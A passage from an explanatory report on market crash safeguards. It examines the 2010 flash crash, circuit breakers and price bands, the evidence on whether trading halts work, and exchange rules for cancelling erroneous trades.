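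Aldrich and colleagues tested the effect of such orders using the whole visible order book, including orders that never traded. Over 34 days, they measured how the E-mini's price moved in the five seconds after a change in the balance of orders. An extra 2,400 contracts for sale at the levels Sarao used, his typical amount, was associated with a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent). In the crash, the price fell about 500 basis points, some 37,000 times as much. The effect was also no longer statistically significant when they excluded 6 May, as one would expect if Sarao had simply been active on a day when prices fell for other reasons. They consider it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, and prefer the agencies' explanation of a large sale in a troubled market.

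Their test measures effects over seconds, or about two minutes in a second version, but Sarao's orders stood for hours. It could therefore miss the effect of a false impression of supply that slowly persuaded buyers to leave. The researchers accept that some programs may have monitored imbalances deep in the order book, and that nobody can disprove such a mechanism afterwards.

A commentary in FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* argues that Sarao's conduct on 6 May did not cause the crash, because he had done the same thing thousands of times. But this shows only that spoofing was not enough on its own to cause a crash. Large sales had also happened before without a crash, and nobody concludes from this that the fund company's sale was irrelevant. The crash may have required several ordinary events to happen together.

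### Blame after ten years

| Date | Time since the crash | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 18 May 2010 | 12 days | The agencies publish hypotheses. |
| 30 September 2010 | Nearly 5 months | The agencies describe the large sale as the trigger. |
| February 2015 | Nearly 5 years | US prosecutors charge Sarao. |
| November 2016 | 6½ years | Sarao pleads guilty. |
| June 2017 | 7 years | Kirilenko and colleagues publish their study in a journal. |
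| 2020 | Nearly 10 years | A judge sentences Sarao. |

The delay arose because investigators needed to know which pattern to look for before the records could help them, not because they lacked records. Within two weeks, CME's investigators had reviewed the critical hour, which contained more than 3 million messages, and Duffy told the Senate that they had found no evidence of improper activity. The CFTC first concentrated on the ten accounts that had bought most and the ten that had sold most. That kind of search can easily miss a trader whose largest orders never trade.

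Complete records also don't show what the trading programs would have done in other circumstances. Aldrich and colleagues point out that nobody can rerun the day without Sarao or without the large sale, and that outsiders cannot inspect the programs to predict how they would have reacted.

Investigators had the same difficulty with the market for US government bonds on 15 October 2014. The yield on the ten-year bond, the annual return to a buyer, moved within a range of 0.37 percentage points but closed only 0.06 points below its opening level. In the most violent part, yields fell and returned in about twelve minutes. The joint report, which found no single cause, appeared nine months later, on 13 July 2015, according to the law firm Proskauer. Staff from five authorities had used non-public data on bonds and futures, according to the U.S. Treasury. The Center for Financial Stability's *Regulators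 Issue Joint Staff Report on Volatility in Treasury Markets* lists the developments the staff thought had contributed: changes in investors' positions and their view of global risks, fewer waiting orders, and shifts in who was trading and supplying liquidity. The list does not identify anyone who should have acted differently.

A chain reaction among lawful programs is a serious problem for liability because it may leave victims with nobody to sue. Higher damages would not necessarily help, because the threat of paying for a crash does little to deter people who have no idea they might cause one. Aldrich and colleagues argue that even if the crash would not have happened without Sarao, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it. Courts could still punish Sarao for the spoofing itself, because that case required proof of his intent, not of what happened to the whole market.

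### Safeguards before explanations

Defenders of investigations can reply that they are mainly useful for teaching regulators what to build. ThinkAdvisor (2010) quoted Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chairman, as saying that the final report confirmed the importance of steps the agency had already taken. The staff had learned that volume is a poor guide to liquidity, that a trading program that ignores price can be dangerous in a weak market, and that buyers can disappear when many firms separately pause trading.

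The dates support a weaker version of this reply. The SEC approved the first circuit breakers for individual shares on 10 June 2010, sixteen weeks before the final report and almost five years before prosecutors charged Sarao. Regulators could act without knowing who had started the fall, but they did need the preliminary findings that liquidity had vanished and that the E-mini had recovered after a pause.

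Some safeguards depend more than others on knowing what causes crashes. A rule against selling programs that ignore price will prevent few crashes if such programs rarely cause them, and stricter policing of spoofing will prevent few if Aldrich and colleagues are right. A trading pause triggered by a set price movement works the same way whoever is selling. Its designers still need to know whether buyers will return during the pause, and the evidence from 6 May comes from a single five-second pause whose effect researchers still dispute.

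## Pausing a whole market

American exchanges run two circuit breakers for shares, and both apply to every trader, regardless of who caused the price to move. One halts the whole market after a steep fall in the S&P 500 index. The other, called limit up-limit down, keeps each security's price within a moving band.

### Halts at 7, 13 and 20 percent

The market-wide system compares the index with its close on the previous day. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advisers from large trading and investment firms, sets out the rules. If the index closed at 6,000 the day before, they work like this:

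| Fall | Index level | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 5,220 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | 4,800 | Halt for the rest of the day | Halt for the rest of the day |

The 7 and 13 percent halts can each happen only once a day. A computer checks the index every second, and when the index crosses a threshold, the exchanges stop trading in more than 9,000 securities and in the options based on them. Index futures stop later because CME's staff learn of the halt on a conference call and stop trading by hand, which took them about a minute each time in March 2020. Traders exchanged about 4,400 futures contracts during those delays.

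Exchanges have set the thresholds both too low and too high. They introduced the first ones in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 percent in a day, and set them in points instead of percentages. As share prices rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage fall. On 27 October 1997 a drop of 350 points, only about 4.5 percent, halted trading for half an hour. The Dow lost another 200 points within 24 minutes of reopening, and a second halt closed the market for the day. SEC staff found little evidence that liquidity had run short enough to justify stopping trading. The exchanges then changed the thresholds to 10, 20 and 30 percent. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9 percent, just short of the first threshold. Even a 10 percent fall would not have halted trading that afternoon, because the rules then allowed no halt at that level after 2:30 p.m. The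 present thresholds date from 2012.

### A $50 share with 5 percent bands

Limit up-limit down, which also grew out of the 2010 crash, applies during the regular trading day, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the current price bands. For securities priced above $3, they are 5 percent either side of a reference price for shares of large companies and actively traded funds, and 10 percent for most others. Cheaper securities have wider bands. The 5 percent bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day.

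The reference price is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. Suppose that it is $50 for a large company's share. Trades can then take place only between $47.50 and $52.50. If heavy selling pushes the price down, the following happens:

1. Sellers use up the bids above $47.50, until the lowest offer in the whole market is at $47.50. The share enters a "limit state", and a 15-second clock starts.
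2. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $47.50, or the sellers cancel, the limit state ends and trading carries on.
3. If the offer is still there after 15 seconds, trading in the share stops everywhere for five minutes.
4. The exchange that lists the share then reopens it.

The bands move with the market, but the reference price changes only if the new average is at least 1 percent away from it. If the reference price is $50, an average of $49.60 would leave it unchanged, while an average of $49.20 would replace it and lower the bottom of the band to $46.74.

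The bands follow the price, so they limit how fast a share can fall but not how far. If the share trades steadily and loses 0.5 percent a minute, the five-minute average stays so close to the current price that the share never reaches its lower band. After an hour it would have fallen 26 percent, to about $37, without a pause. A sudden drop of 5 percent, however, would stop trading in it within seconds.

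In 2025 American securities entered 97,195 limit states, and 10,763 of them, about one in nine, led to trading pauses. There were about 43 pauses a day, and the annual total was 22.5 percent higher than in 2024. Roughly 65 percent of the pauses were in shares of smaller companies priced at $3 or more. The LULD Plan Operating Committee, which represents the exchanges and FINRA, saw no need to change the price bands. Most limit states ended within 15 seconds, but the committee's figures do not measure whether the pauses helped.

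Trading at night needs a different design, because there are fewer buyers to bring back. Some exchanges have permission to trade 23 hours a day, five days a week, and in August 2026 the SEC approved temporary price bands for 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) gives 6 December 2026 as the expected start. The bands stay fixed all night and are based on two prices, the official close and the last ordinary-sized trade by 7:45 p.m., so that they take account of evening news. The lower limit is 20 percent below the lower price, and the upper limit is 20 percent above the higher one. If a share closes at $50 and that last evening trade is at $48, its limits for the night are $38.40 and $60.

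Reaching a night band does not trigger an automatic pause. The listing exchange may halt the share if the band is preventing the market from finding a price, but the halt then lasts until the night session ends. The SEC reasoned that trading should resume when liquidity is likely to be higher. The exchanges will use data from the first months to propose permanent rules.

### The four halts of March 2020

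The 2012 thresholds had never stopped the market until the Covid-19 pandemic, when the index reached the first of them four times in eight trading days:

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

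The index fell further after every halt, though its total fall for the day never reached 13 percent. This does not mean the halts failed, because the pandemic had made companies less valuable, and a rule that held the index at 7 percent down would have kept prices too high.

To assess whether the halts had made trading calmer, the MWCB Working Group compared the four days with halts to January 2020, before the turmoil, and to the other days between 24 February and 1 May. Its main measure was how far the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer moved from one second to the next. These movements were unusually large before the halts and soon settled at about the level of the other turbulent days. Every share in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The opening and reopening auctions together had about the same volume as a normal January opening, so buyers and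 sellers had not withdrawn. The group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm.

That conclusion is stronger than the comparison can support. Three of the halts began within six minutes of the opening. The first 15 minutes are normally the most volatile and least liquid part of the day, according to an SEC staff study summarised in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. Trading would probably have become calmer during the morning even without a halt. The midday halt of 18 March avoids this problem, but it is a single case. The group's members also run the system or trade under it.

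*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses difference-in-differences, a method that deals better with such trends. It compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period, so that whatever moved both groups cancels out. The study finds that the March halts made shares more volatile immediately after reopening and widened the spread, the gap between the best bid and the best offer. But the halts also increased trading and, in particular, brought in buyers for the shares that had fallen most. The study concludes that, on balance, the halts helped to stabilise the market.

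### What European halts changed

Trading was also rough at reopening and calmer afterwards in a much larger set of European halts. EU exchanges have circuit breakers for individual securities but not for the whole market. A typical one switches the security from continuous trading to an auction of a few minutes, in which traders can enter, change and cancel orders before the exchange matches them all at one price. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) covers 8,896 such halts from April to December 2016, in a sample of 10,000 shares, funds and other instruments.

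They compared each security after its halt with the same security just before it. To keep other interruptions out of the comparison, they dropped halts in the first and last 15 minutes of the day and halts that came within ten minutes of another one. That left 4,250. For shares, the average changes were as follows, in basis points:

| Minutes compared on each side of the halt | Change in volatility | Change in spread |
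|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.39 (not statistically significant) | +3.44 |
| 5 | −0.36 | +1.84 |
| 10 | −1.70 | +0.79 |

Prices were steadier over ten minutes, but trading cost more, especially at first. The amounts are small. An extra spread of 3.44 basis points adds about €3.44 to the cost of buying and then selling €10,000 of shares.

Changes were much larger in extreme conditions. On 24 June 2016, the day after Britain voted to leave the EU, exchanges halted trading in the sample's securities 1,250 times, and 658 of those halts came within ten minutes of another in the same security. When halts clustered like this, volatility was 24 basis points lower after the last halt than before the first, and the spread was 60 basis points narrower.

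Comparing trading before and after a halt can overstate the halt's effect, because breakers trip when prices are moving unusually fast, and such movements tend to slow down anyway. Guillaumie and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell what would have happened without the halts. They considered comparing halted shares with similar shares that kept trading, but decided against it because a halt in one share can affect trading in the others.

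They did find a comparison for another question, which is whether a halt helps traders to settle on a new price. They used two equations:

*price change from before to after the halt = a + b × price change up to the halt + surprise*

*price change in the halt's auction = c + d × surprise + error*.

The "surprise" is the part of the eventual price change that the earlier trend did not predict, and *d* is the fraction of it that the auction had already captured. For auctions after a halt, *d* was 0.34, so if a share ended up 1 percent lower than its earlier trend implied, the auction typically accounted for about a third of that difference and later trading for the rest. For the auctions that some exchanges hold at midday on ordinary days, *d* was 0.12. Auctions after a halt therefore seem to gather useful information, although midday auctions are an imperfect comparison because no emergency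 precedes them.

A study of the London Stock Exchange by Brugler and Linton, described by Guillaumie and colleagues, comes closer to a fair test because it compares halts with near misses, such as a fall of 9 percent where the threshold is 10. The two are almost equally alarming, but only one leads to a halt. After a halt caused by a falling price, trading in the halted share was worse than after a near miss. But the halts seemed to stop poor trading conditions from spreading to other shares. If so, a halt leaves the owners of one share worse off but benefits everyone else, and a study that looks only at the halted share will underestimate how useful breakers are.

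### The rush to sell before a halt

These comparisons all start around the time of a halt, so they could mislead if the breaker itself had helped cause the fall. Subrahmanyam described this possibility in 1994 and named it the "magnet effect". Traders who fear being locked in sell early, which pushes the price towards the threshold.

Suppose a fund must raise cash today and would lose £100,000 if it could not. The market is down 6 percent, and a further fall will close it until tomorrow. Selling at once costs the fund £20,000 more than selling patiently, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a closure is above 20 percent. Once several funds reason this way, their selling makes a closure more likely, which gives others a reason to sell too. The length of a halt matters as much as its threshold. If the halt lasted only 15 minutes and the delay cost the fund £5,000, the fund would have no reason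 to spend £20,000 to avoid the delay.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market that halts trading when prices fall to a set threshold. As the market nears the threshold, prices become much more volatile, large falls become more likely than large rises, and trading surges. These changes make a halt more likely than if traders had ignored the rule. The paper's data support these predictions. In the model, circuit breakers can leave investors as a whole better or worse off, so Chen and colleagues do not conclude that they are always harmful.

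China's experience in January 2016 fits the theory well. A new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, fell 5 percent, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7 percent. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached both thresholds. It reached both again on 7 January, and the market closed 30 minutes after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, and the index rose 2 percent the next day.

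The Chinese thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who could not sell before the first halt had good reason to sell as soon as it ended. In the American system, the index must fall another six points after the first halt to trigger the second, and each halt lasts only 15 minutes. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts on the two days delayed the market's adjustment to a new price and added to volatility. But Chinese shares were already under strain when the rule took effect, so it is hard to say how much of the fall would have happened without it. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the model, told MIT Sloan that the experiment was clearly unsuccessful, but asked whether a different design could have prevented the outcome.

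Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Studies of Taiwan, India and Korea found that trading or prices accelerated near a limit, though in Taiwan this happened mainly near the upper limit and in India only near the lower one. Brogaard and Roshak found no such effect in the United States, where regulators introduced breakers for individual shares in stages after the 2010 crash. They compared shares that already had a breaker with shares that did not yet have one, and found that breakers made extreme price moves rarer and less severe. They suggest that well-informed traders held back near the threshold because a halt would prevent them from profiting from what they knew. Those breakers stopped trading in one share for a few minutes, whereas China's could stop trading in every share for a day, so traders there had much more reason to fear a halt.

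The MWCB Working Group also saw no magnet effect in March 2020. On 11 March the index fell 6.07 percent and then rose again before reaching the 7 percent threshold, and on 16 March it fell 12.18 percent without reaching the 13 percent threshold. This is weak evidence against the effect, because the theory predicts faster selling near a threshold, not that every fall will reach it. On 16 March the index also crossed 7 percent about a second after the opening, which left no time for a rush to sell during the regular session before that threshold. The group drew no conclusion about the 20 percent threshold, where the market closes for the day and the theory predicts the strongest effect.

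One remedy is to make halts harder to predict. Subrahmanyam's analysis suggests triggering them partly at random, and about half of the EU exchanges that Guillaumie and colleagues examined do not publish their thresholds. But market makers who do not know when trading will stop, or for how long, may be less willing to supply the orders needed in a falling market.

### 24 August 2015: halts that got in each other's way

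On the morning of 24 August 2015, after a weekend of worry about the world economy, many separate safeguards in the American market operated at once. SEC staff counted 1,278 limit up-limit down halts in 471 securities. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* links most of the trouble to exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares or other assets and trade like shares themselves. These funds and similar products accounted for 1,058 of the halts.

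In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, SEC economists Gerig and Murphy (2016) looked for what distinguished the 302 funds that paused from the other 1,267. They compared the morning's trading in a sample of 926 funds with that of the four previous Mondays. Funds with the largest jumps in volume were seven times as likely to pause as those with the smallest, and funds that lost the most waiting orders were five times as likely to pause as those that lost the fewest. The best predictor was how closely a fund usually moved with the S&P 500. The quarter of funds that followed it most closely were 21 times as likely to pause as the quarter that followed it least. Investors who want to leave the whole market quickly tend to sell the funds that follow the index closely.

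A market maker works out what a fund is worth from the prices of the shares in the fund. That morning many of those prices were missing. The New York Stock Exchange opens some shares partly by hand when markets are volatile, and five minutes into the day it had opened only 38 percent of its S&P 500 companies. The delay was a safeguard, meant to find a sensible first price for each share. But it left market makers without a reliable value for the funds, and the funds' prices fell far enough to trigger pauses in their trading too.

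The late openings also kept the market-wide breaker from triggering. SPY, the large fund that tracks the S&P 500, fell 7.8 percent, more than the 7 percent needed for a halt. But the index itself showed a fall of only 5.2 percent, according to the SEC staff study that Hedge Fund Alpha reproduces. The company that calculates the index was still using Friday's closing prices for shares that had not opened in New York. More than a fifth of the companies in the index fell by 10 percent or more that morning. A threshold depends on measurements that tend to fail in the same conditions that call for a halt.

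Reopening caused further trouble. ICI, the trade association for American investment funds, argued that the pauses had worked but that exchanges restarted trading in different ways. NYSE Arca, which lists many funds, held an auction and required the new price to be within a certain range of the last one. The association had an interest in blaming the exchanges rather than the funds, but later evidence supports its point about reopening. In March 2020, only some exchanges extended a reopening auction if the price was still too far from the last one. Without such an extension, trading in a fund was more likely to pause again within half an hour. Nasdaq had no extension at the time but has since adopted one.

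### Pausing one market while others stay open

The same share often trades on several exchanges, so when one exchange halts it, traders may be able to move to another. Guillaumie and colleagues found that whether they do depends on which exchange stops. When a smaller exchange halted a share, new orders on the share's main exchange rose by 28 percent and spreads there hardly changed. When the main exchange halted it, trading on the smaller ones dried up although they were officially open, because most traders were waiting for the main exchange to produce a price. The researchers call this a "hidden" circuit breaker. Traders on the smaller exchanges cancelled more than two orders for every new one they sent, and the typical spread widened from 40 to 110 basis points, or from 4 cents to 11 on a €10 share.

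Anyone who had to sell at that moment on a smaller exchange lost heavily, but the harm was limited because most people could wait. A currency market is more exposed because dealers all over the world trade directly with one another and no one can stop them all. In the early hours of 7 October 2016, when few people were trading in Asia and the London trading day had not begun, the pound fell about 9 percent against the dollar within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. During the fall, CME's safeguards paused its futures on the pound. Many dealers' programs relied on the price of those futures to set their own quotes and to hedge what they bought. Without that price, some stopped quoting, and the pound continued to fall in the much larger market that had stayed open. The Markets Committee of the Bank for International Settlements, a forum of central bank officials, investigated and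 found no single cause. It listed the pause among several factors that probably made the fall worse, along with the time of day and the automatic selling that began as the price dropped.

Cryptocurrency exchanges have no common halt. Many let customers trade with borrowed money and automatically close a customer's position when the collateral behind it loses too much value. On 10 October 2025 President Trump threatened new tariffs on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. Within about a day exchanges had closed more than $19 billion of customers' positions, according to the data firm CoinGlass. Each forced sale lowered prices and could trigger another. USDe, a token designed to be worth one dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, but stayed near a dollar elsewhere. Customers who had pledged it as collateral on Binance could lose their positions because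 of a price found only on that exchange.

A coordinated pause might have given buyers time to notice that gap and close it. If one exchange had paused alone, it would have faced the reverse of the problem with the pound, with its customers unable to add collateral or sell while prices elsewhere kept moving. Halting forced sales also leaves the exchange holding loans that may no longer have enough collateral. The episode shows how far a chain of automatic selling can run when nothing interrupts it, but it cannot show that a halt would have ended it sooner.

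### What people can do with the time

A pause helps only if it gives someone enough time to do something useful. Five minutes is plenty for a market maker's staff to check whether a price is real and switch their programs back on, but it is often too short to find a mistake. The Citigroup trader who entered the $444 billion basket took 14 minutes after the warnings to find the error and cancel the orders. A 15-minute halt would have been just long enough, but a five-minute pause would have ended before the trader knew anything was wrong.

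A trading pause does not repair a faulty program. Knight Capital's router was sending orders in 154 stocks. Five-minute pauses in some of those stocks would have reduced the damage there, but the router would have kept sending orders in the rest and resumed in the paused stocks when they reopened.

A breaker measures how far a price has moved from an earlier one, not what a share is worth, so it responds in the same way whether the cause is a typing error or a pandemic. A pause gives buyers a chance to return and correct a mistaken fall, but it postpones a fall that reflects real news, as it did four times in March 2020. The exchange does not need to know which kind of fall it faces if the halt is short enough to do little harm when the fall is justified. That is a good reason to prefer several brief pauses to one long closure.

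Trades made before a pause still stand unless the exchange cancels them. Someone who sold a share for a tenth of its value seconds before the halt is left with that price even after the market calms.

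## Cancelling trades after they are made

American stock exchanges' rules allow them to cancel or adjust a finished trade, like that sale, if its price was far enough from the market price. Such a trade is called clearly erroneous. In practice, the decision depends on the price, so a trade caused by a typing error stands if it was close to the market price.

### Who can ask, and how exchanges decide

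Only a member firm of the exchange can request a review, so an ordinary investor has to go through a broker. MIAX Pearl (2022), a small US exchange, takes requests through an online form. The usual deadline is 30 minutes after the trade. An exchange officer can also start a review without a request, and a firm that disagrees with the decision can appeal.

The exchange compares the disputed price with a reference price, normally the last sale anywhere in the market just before the trade. The exchange did not choose a five-minute average, which would match the price bands, because calculating one for each dispute could take too long, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe BZX Exchange, Inc.; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2022).

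The exchange then applies a percentage threshold. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* lists the figures that applied after 2010 to a share whose trading a circuit breaker had paused. A much wider threshold applied when an event affected twenty or more securities at once:

| Situation | Threshold | Example: a sale that the exchange could cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Share priced at $25 or less | 10% | $20 share sold at $18 or less |
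| Share priced above $25, up to $50 | 5% | $40 share sold at $38 or less |
| Share priced above $50 | 3% | $60 share sold at $58.20 or less |
| Twenty or more securities affected | 30% | $40 share sold at $28 or less |

A wide threshold makes sense for large events. If many shares fall together, the cause is more likely to be real news, and cancelling the trades would disrupt far more people's plans.

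### The 60 percent line of 6 May 2010

The exchanges had no such figure ready for the flash crash. Schapiro (2010) told the Senate in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* that officials from each exchange worked out a common standard as the market closed that day. The exchanges cancelled trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60 percent away from the last trade at or before 2:40. This removed more than 20,000 trades in 326 securities, about 70 percent of which were exchange-traded funds. Several options exchanges also cancelled trades the next day.

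The cancellation threshold covered trades in shares that had sold for a penny, and in Sotheby's, the auction house, whose shares had briefly traded at almost $100,000. It did not help people with large but less extreme losses. Procter & Gamble, one of the biggest American companies, fell 36 percent below its 2:40 price, to $39.37, which was not far enough for trades to be cancelled. Someone who sold 1,000 shares at that price received about $22,000 less than they would have a few minutes earlier.

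Not all the sellers whose trades the exchanges cancelled were ordinary investors. The CFTC and SEC staffs found that short sales (sales of borrowed shares) made up about 70 percent of the trades against stub quotes between 2:45 and 2:50, and about 90 percent in the following five minutes. Cancellation protected anyone who had sent an order without a sensible price limit, including traders who could have set one.

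### Left with half a trade

Cancellation can cause losses for a trader who did nothing wrong. Suppose a share traded at $40 at 2:40. As the price collapses, a trader buys 1,000 shares at $15, then resells them at $35 when it recovers, for a profit of $20,000. That evening the exchange cancels the purchase because $15 is more than 60 percent below $40. The resale at $35 is within the limit, so it stands. The trader now must deliver 1,000 shares they don't own. If the shares cost $40 the next morning, the trader loses $5,000, and a higher price would increase the loss.

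The trader who bought at $15 did so when almost nobody else would, and a collapsing market needs such buyers. When the trade is cancelled, the seller gets back shares worth $40.

An exchange can reduce the damage by adjusting the price instead of cancelling the trade. Options and futures exchanges often do this, while stock exchanges generally cancel. If the exchange raised the purchase price from $15 to $36, the trader would lose only $1,000 and would not have to find replacement shares. But adjustment binds people to prices they never accepted. A buyer who had meant to spend $15,000 and keep the shares would owe $36,000.

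### Why an uncertain line drives buyers away

Firms that buy and resell quickly for small profits are most at risk when they cannot predict the price cutoff for cancelling trades. Suppose a market maker buys 1,000 shares at $15.95 and resells them at $16.05, earning $100. If the exchange later cancels all trades at $16 or below, it cancels the purchase but not the resale. If the firm has to replace the shares at $40, it pays $23,950 more than it received for them.

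During the crash the firm does not know where the line will be. If it could be anywhere between $10 and $30 with equal probability, there is a 0.5 percent chance that it will fall in the ten-cent gap between the two prices. The expected loss from this is about $120, more than the $100 the firm hopes to earn, so it does better to stop trading. If the firm knew in advance that the line was at $16, it could avoid buying just below that price and selling just above it.

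Market makers told investigators that one of their worries on 6 May was that trades would be cancelled. In *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011), the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee, a panel of economists, former regulators and industry figures, concluded that unclear cancellation rules had added to traders' uncertainty and that some fast traders withdraw when uncertain. It called for market rules to be designed before an event rather than after it. The committee relied on testimony and the agencies' reports. Neither the committee nor the agencies' staffs measured how many buyers left for fear of cancellations and how many left because of late price data or their own risk limits.

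### Knight's trades and the fixed thresholds

In September 2010 the SEC approved new rules for cancelling trades as a pilot. The rules treated events involving twenty or more securities uniformly and gave exchanges less freedom to depart from the fixed thresholds.

Knight Capital's malfunction on 1 August 2012 tested whether the exchanges would keep to their cancellation thresholds. According to the Daily Maverick, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved at least 30 percent from the opening price. One of them was Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the night before and rose above $14. Harley-Davidson's shares fell 12 percent, from $43.23 to $37.84. Those trades might have been cancelled under the 5 percent threshold if Harley-Davidson had been the only stock involved, but they stood under the 30 percent threshold. Knight's shareholders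 lost 70 percent of their stake in the company.

Schapiro defended the result at an industry meeting that autumn. Financial Planning reported that she saw no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's mistakes and told firms that the SEC would not go beyond the cancellation rules. She argued that cancelling everything would have left many of Knight's trading partners with half a trade, like the buyer at $15. It would also have relieved Knight of most of the cost of its own carelessness and given other firms less reason to build an automatic stop.

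Keeping to the rules also has drawbacks. Some of Knight's trading partners made money only because its router was faulty, and a firm that fails after an honest mistake may lose other people's money too. Even so, a firm can prepare for a threshold it knows beforehand, which it can't do if cancellation depends on a regulator's sympathy.

### From thresholds to price bands

Cancellation rules and the first circuit breakers for individual shares left a gap. The breakers paused trading in a share after its price had moved 10 percent, but they did not prevent the trade that triggered the pause. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee pointed out that a single mistaken trade could stop all trading in a share for five minutes and still appear in the published prices. Limit up-limit down closed most of this gap by preventing trades outside a moving price band.

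For almost a decade the exchanges kept both the price bands and the cancellation thresholds, even though they could cancel trades that the bands allowed. For a large company's share with a reference price of $60, the 5 percent band allowed trades down to $57, but the 3 percent cancellation threshold was $58.20. An exchange could let a sale at $57.60 through its own price check and then cancel it. When the exchanges proposed the bands, two respondents asked for trades inside them to stand, but the exchanges wanted to see first how the two systems worked together.

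The rule that the SEC approved for Cboe's BZX exchange in September 2022 made the bands decisive. Other exchanges and FINRA were to adopt matching rules, with a common start in October. During regular hours, a trade inside the bands now stands. An exchange can still review trades in a few situations:

- The security has no price bands, as with rights and warrants, or the bands were not available at the time.
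- A technical fault at the exchange let a trade through outside the bands, or the trade took place after the listing exchange had halted the security.
- The reference price was wrong. If a company splits each $100 share into two, for instance, sensible trades at about $50 will look absurd beside the old price, so the exchange may use $50 instead.

Before the market opens and after it closes, exchanges still use the older percentage thresholds, because the regular bands do not apply then.

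### What the bands miss

On 24 January 2023 the New York Stock Exchange mistakenly ran its main and backup trading systems at the same time. As a result, the main system treated the opening auctions of 2,824 securities as if they had already happened, according to BNN Bloomberg's *NYSE fined 9 million by SEC over glitch that disrupted stock market* (2026). Trading in these securities began without the auction that normally sets a sensible first price, and prices swung wildly. The exception for missing price bands allowed the exchange to cancel about 4,341 trades in 251 securities that had taken place before the bands arrived and too far from the reference price, according to its statement in Markets Media.

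The exchange took 39 minutes to realise what had gone wrong. By then the 30-minute deadline for requests about the first trades had passed, but the exchange could also act without a request.

The bands gave much less protection to buyers of shares in Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company, on 3 June 2024. A data fault made its most expensive class of shares appear to drop from more than $620,000 to $185. The exchange cancelled the trades made at $185, according to Fortune (2024). Without the cancellation, five shares bought for $925 would have been worth over $3 million.

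The apparent drop also attracted buyers, who placed market orders while trading was halted. When the share reopened, its price climbed past $741,000, then fell by more than $100,000 in a single step. It closed at $631,110. Interactive Brokers (2024), whose customers were among the buyers, asked the exchanges to cancel the highest-priced trades. The exchanges replied that they had no authority to review those trades because they were inside the price bands. The broker took a $48 million loss, according to Bloomberg News' *Interactive Brokers Books $48 Million Loss on NYSE Glitch* (2024).

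Its complaint is self-interested, but the weakness it describes is real. Price bands move with the price, so each new trade in a runaway rise can look acceptable. Under the older rule, an exchange might have had the discretion to help. The more certain rule lets some plainly bad trades stand, though the buyers could have protected themselves with a price limit.

### The European approach

MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, requires exchanges to be able to cancel, vary or correct any transaction in exceptional cases. The directive sets no common price threshold for cancelling trades, so each exchange sets its own. This lets exchanges use more of their own judgment, but a trader who buys on one exchange and sells on another may face different rules for the two halves of the deal.

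Citigroup's mistaken sales of May 2022 show that the power to cancel trades gives little protection to the firm that made the error. An index of European shares fell by only about 4 percent, so most of the sales were probably too close to normal prices to be cancelled as exceptional.

### What makes a trade reversible

Exchanges can cancel a trade after it is made only because of arrangements made beforehand. They keep a central record of every trade and know which member firms were involved, and those firms have already agreed to accept the exchange's decisions. Because trades settle later, the clearing house can simply recalculate what each firm owes.

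Faster settlement leaves less time to cancel trades. American stock trades took three business days to settle in 2010 and two in January 2023, when the New York Stock Exchange did not make some of its cancellations until the day after the trades. Trades now settle after one business day, so a cancellation made that late would fall on the settlement date. An exchange or court can still order compensation later, but then somebody has to recover shares or money that may already have gone to someone else.

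A transfer on a public blockchain, such as Bitcoin or Ethereum, normally cannot be cancelled. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain. Its records are complete and public, but an account number need not reveal its owner, and no central operator has the authority to correct an entry. The transfer is also the settlement, and it usually becomes final within minutes or about an hour. If someone sends money to the wrong account, only the recipient can send it back. Some tokens are an exception because their code allows the company that issues them to freeze them.

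The best-known reversal on Ethereum needed agreement across the network. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by a program, and took 3.6 million ether, the network's currency, then worth about $50 million. The fund's code prevented the attacker from withdrawing the money for several weeks. In July most of the network adopted new software that returned the ether to investors, while a minority refused and continued the old ledger as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic. The delay in the code gave the network time to act, much like the gap between a trade and its settlement. If the attacker had been able to sell the ether at once, reversing the theft would have taken it from whoever had bought it.

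## Fines, damages and prosecutions

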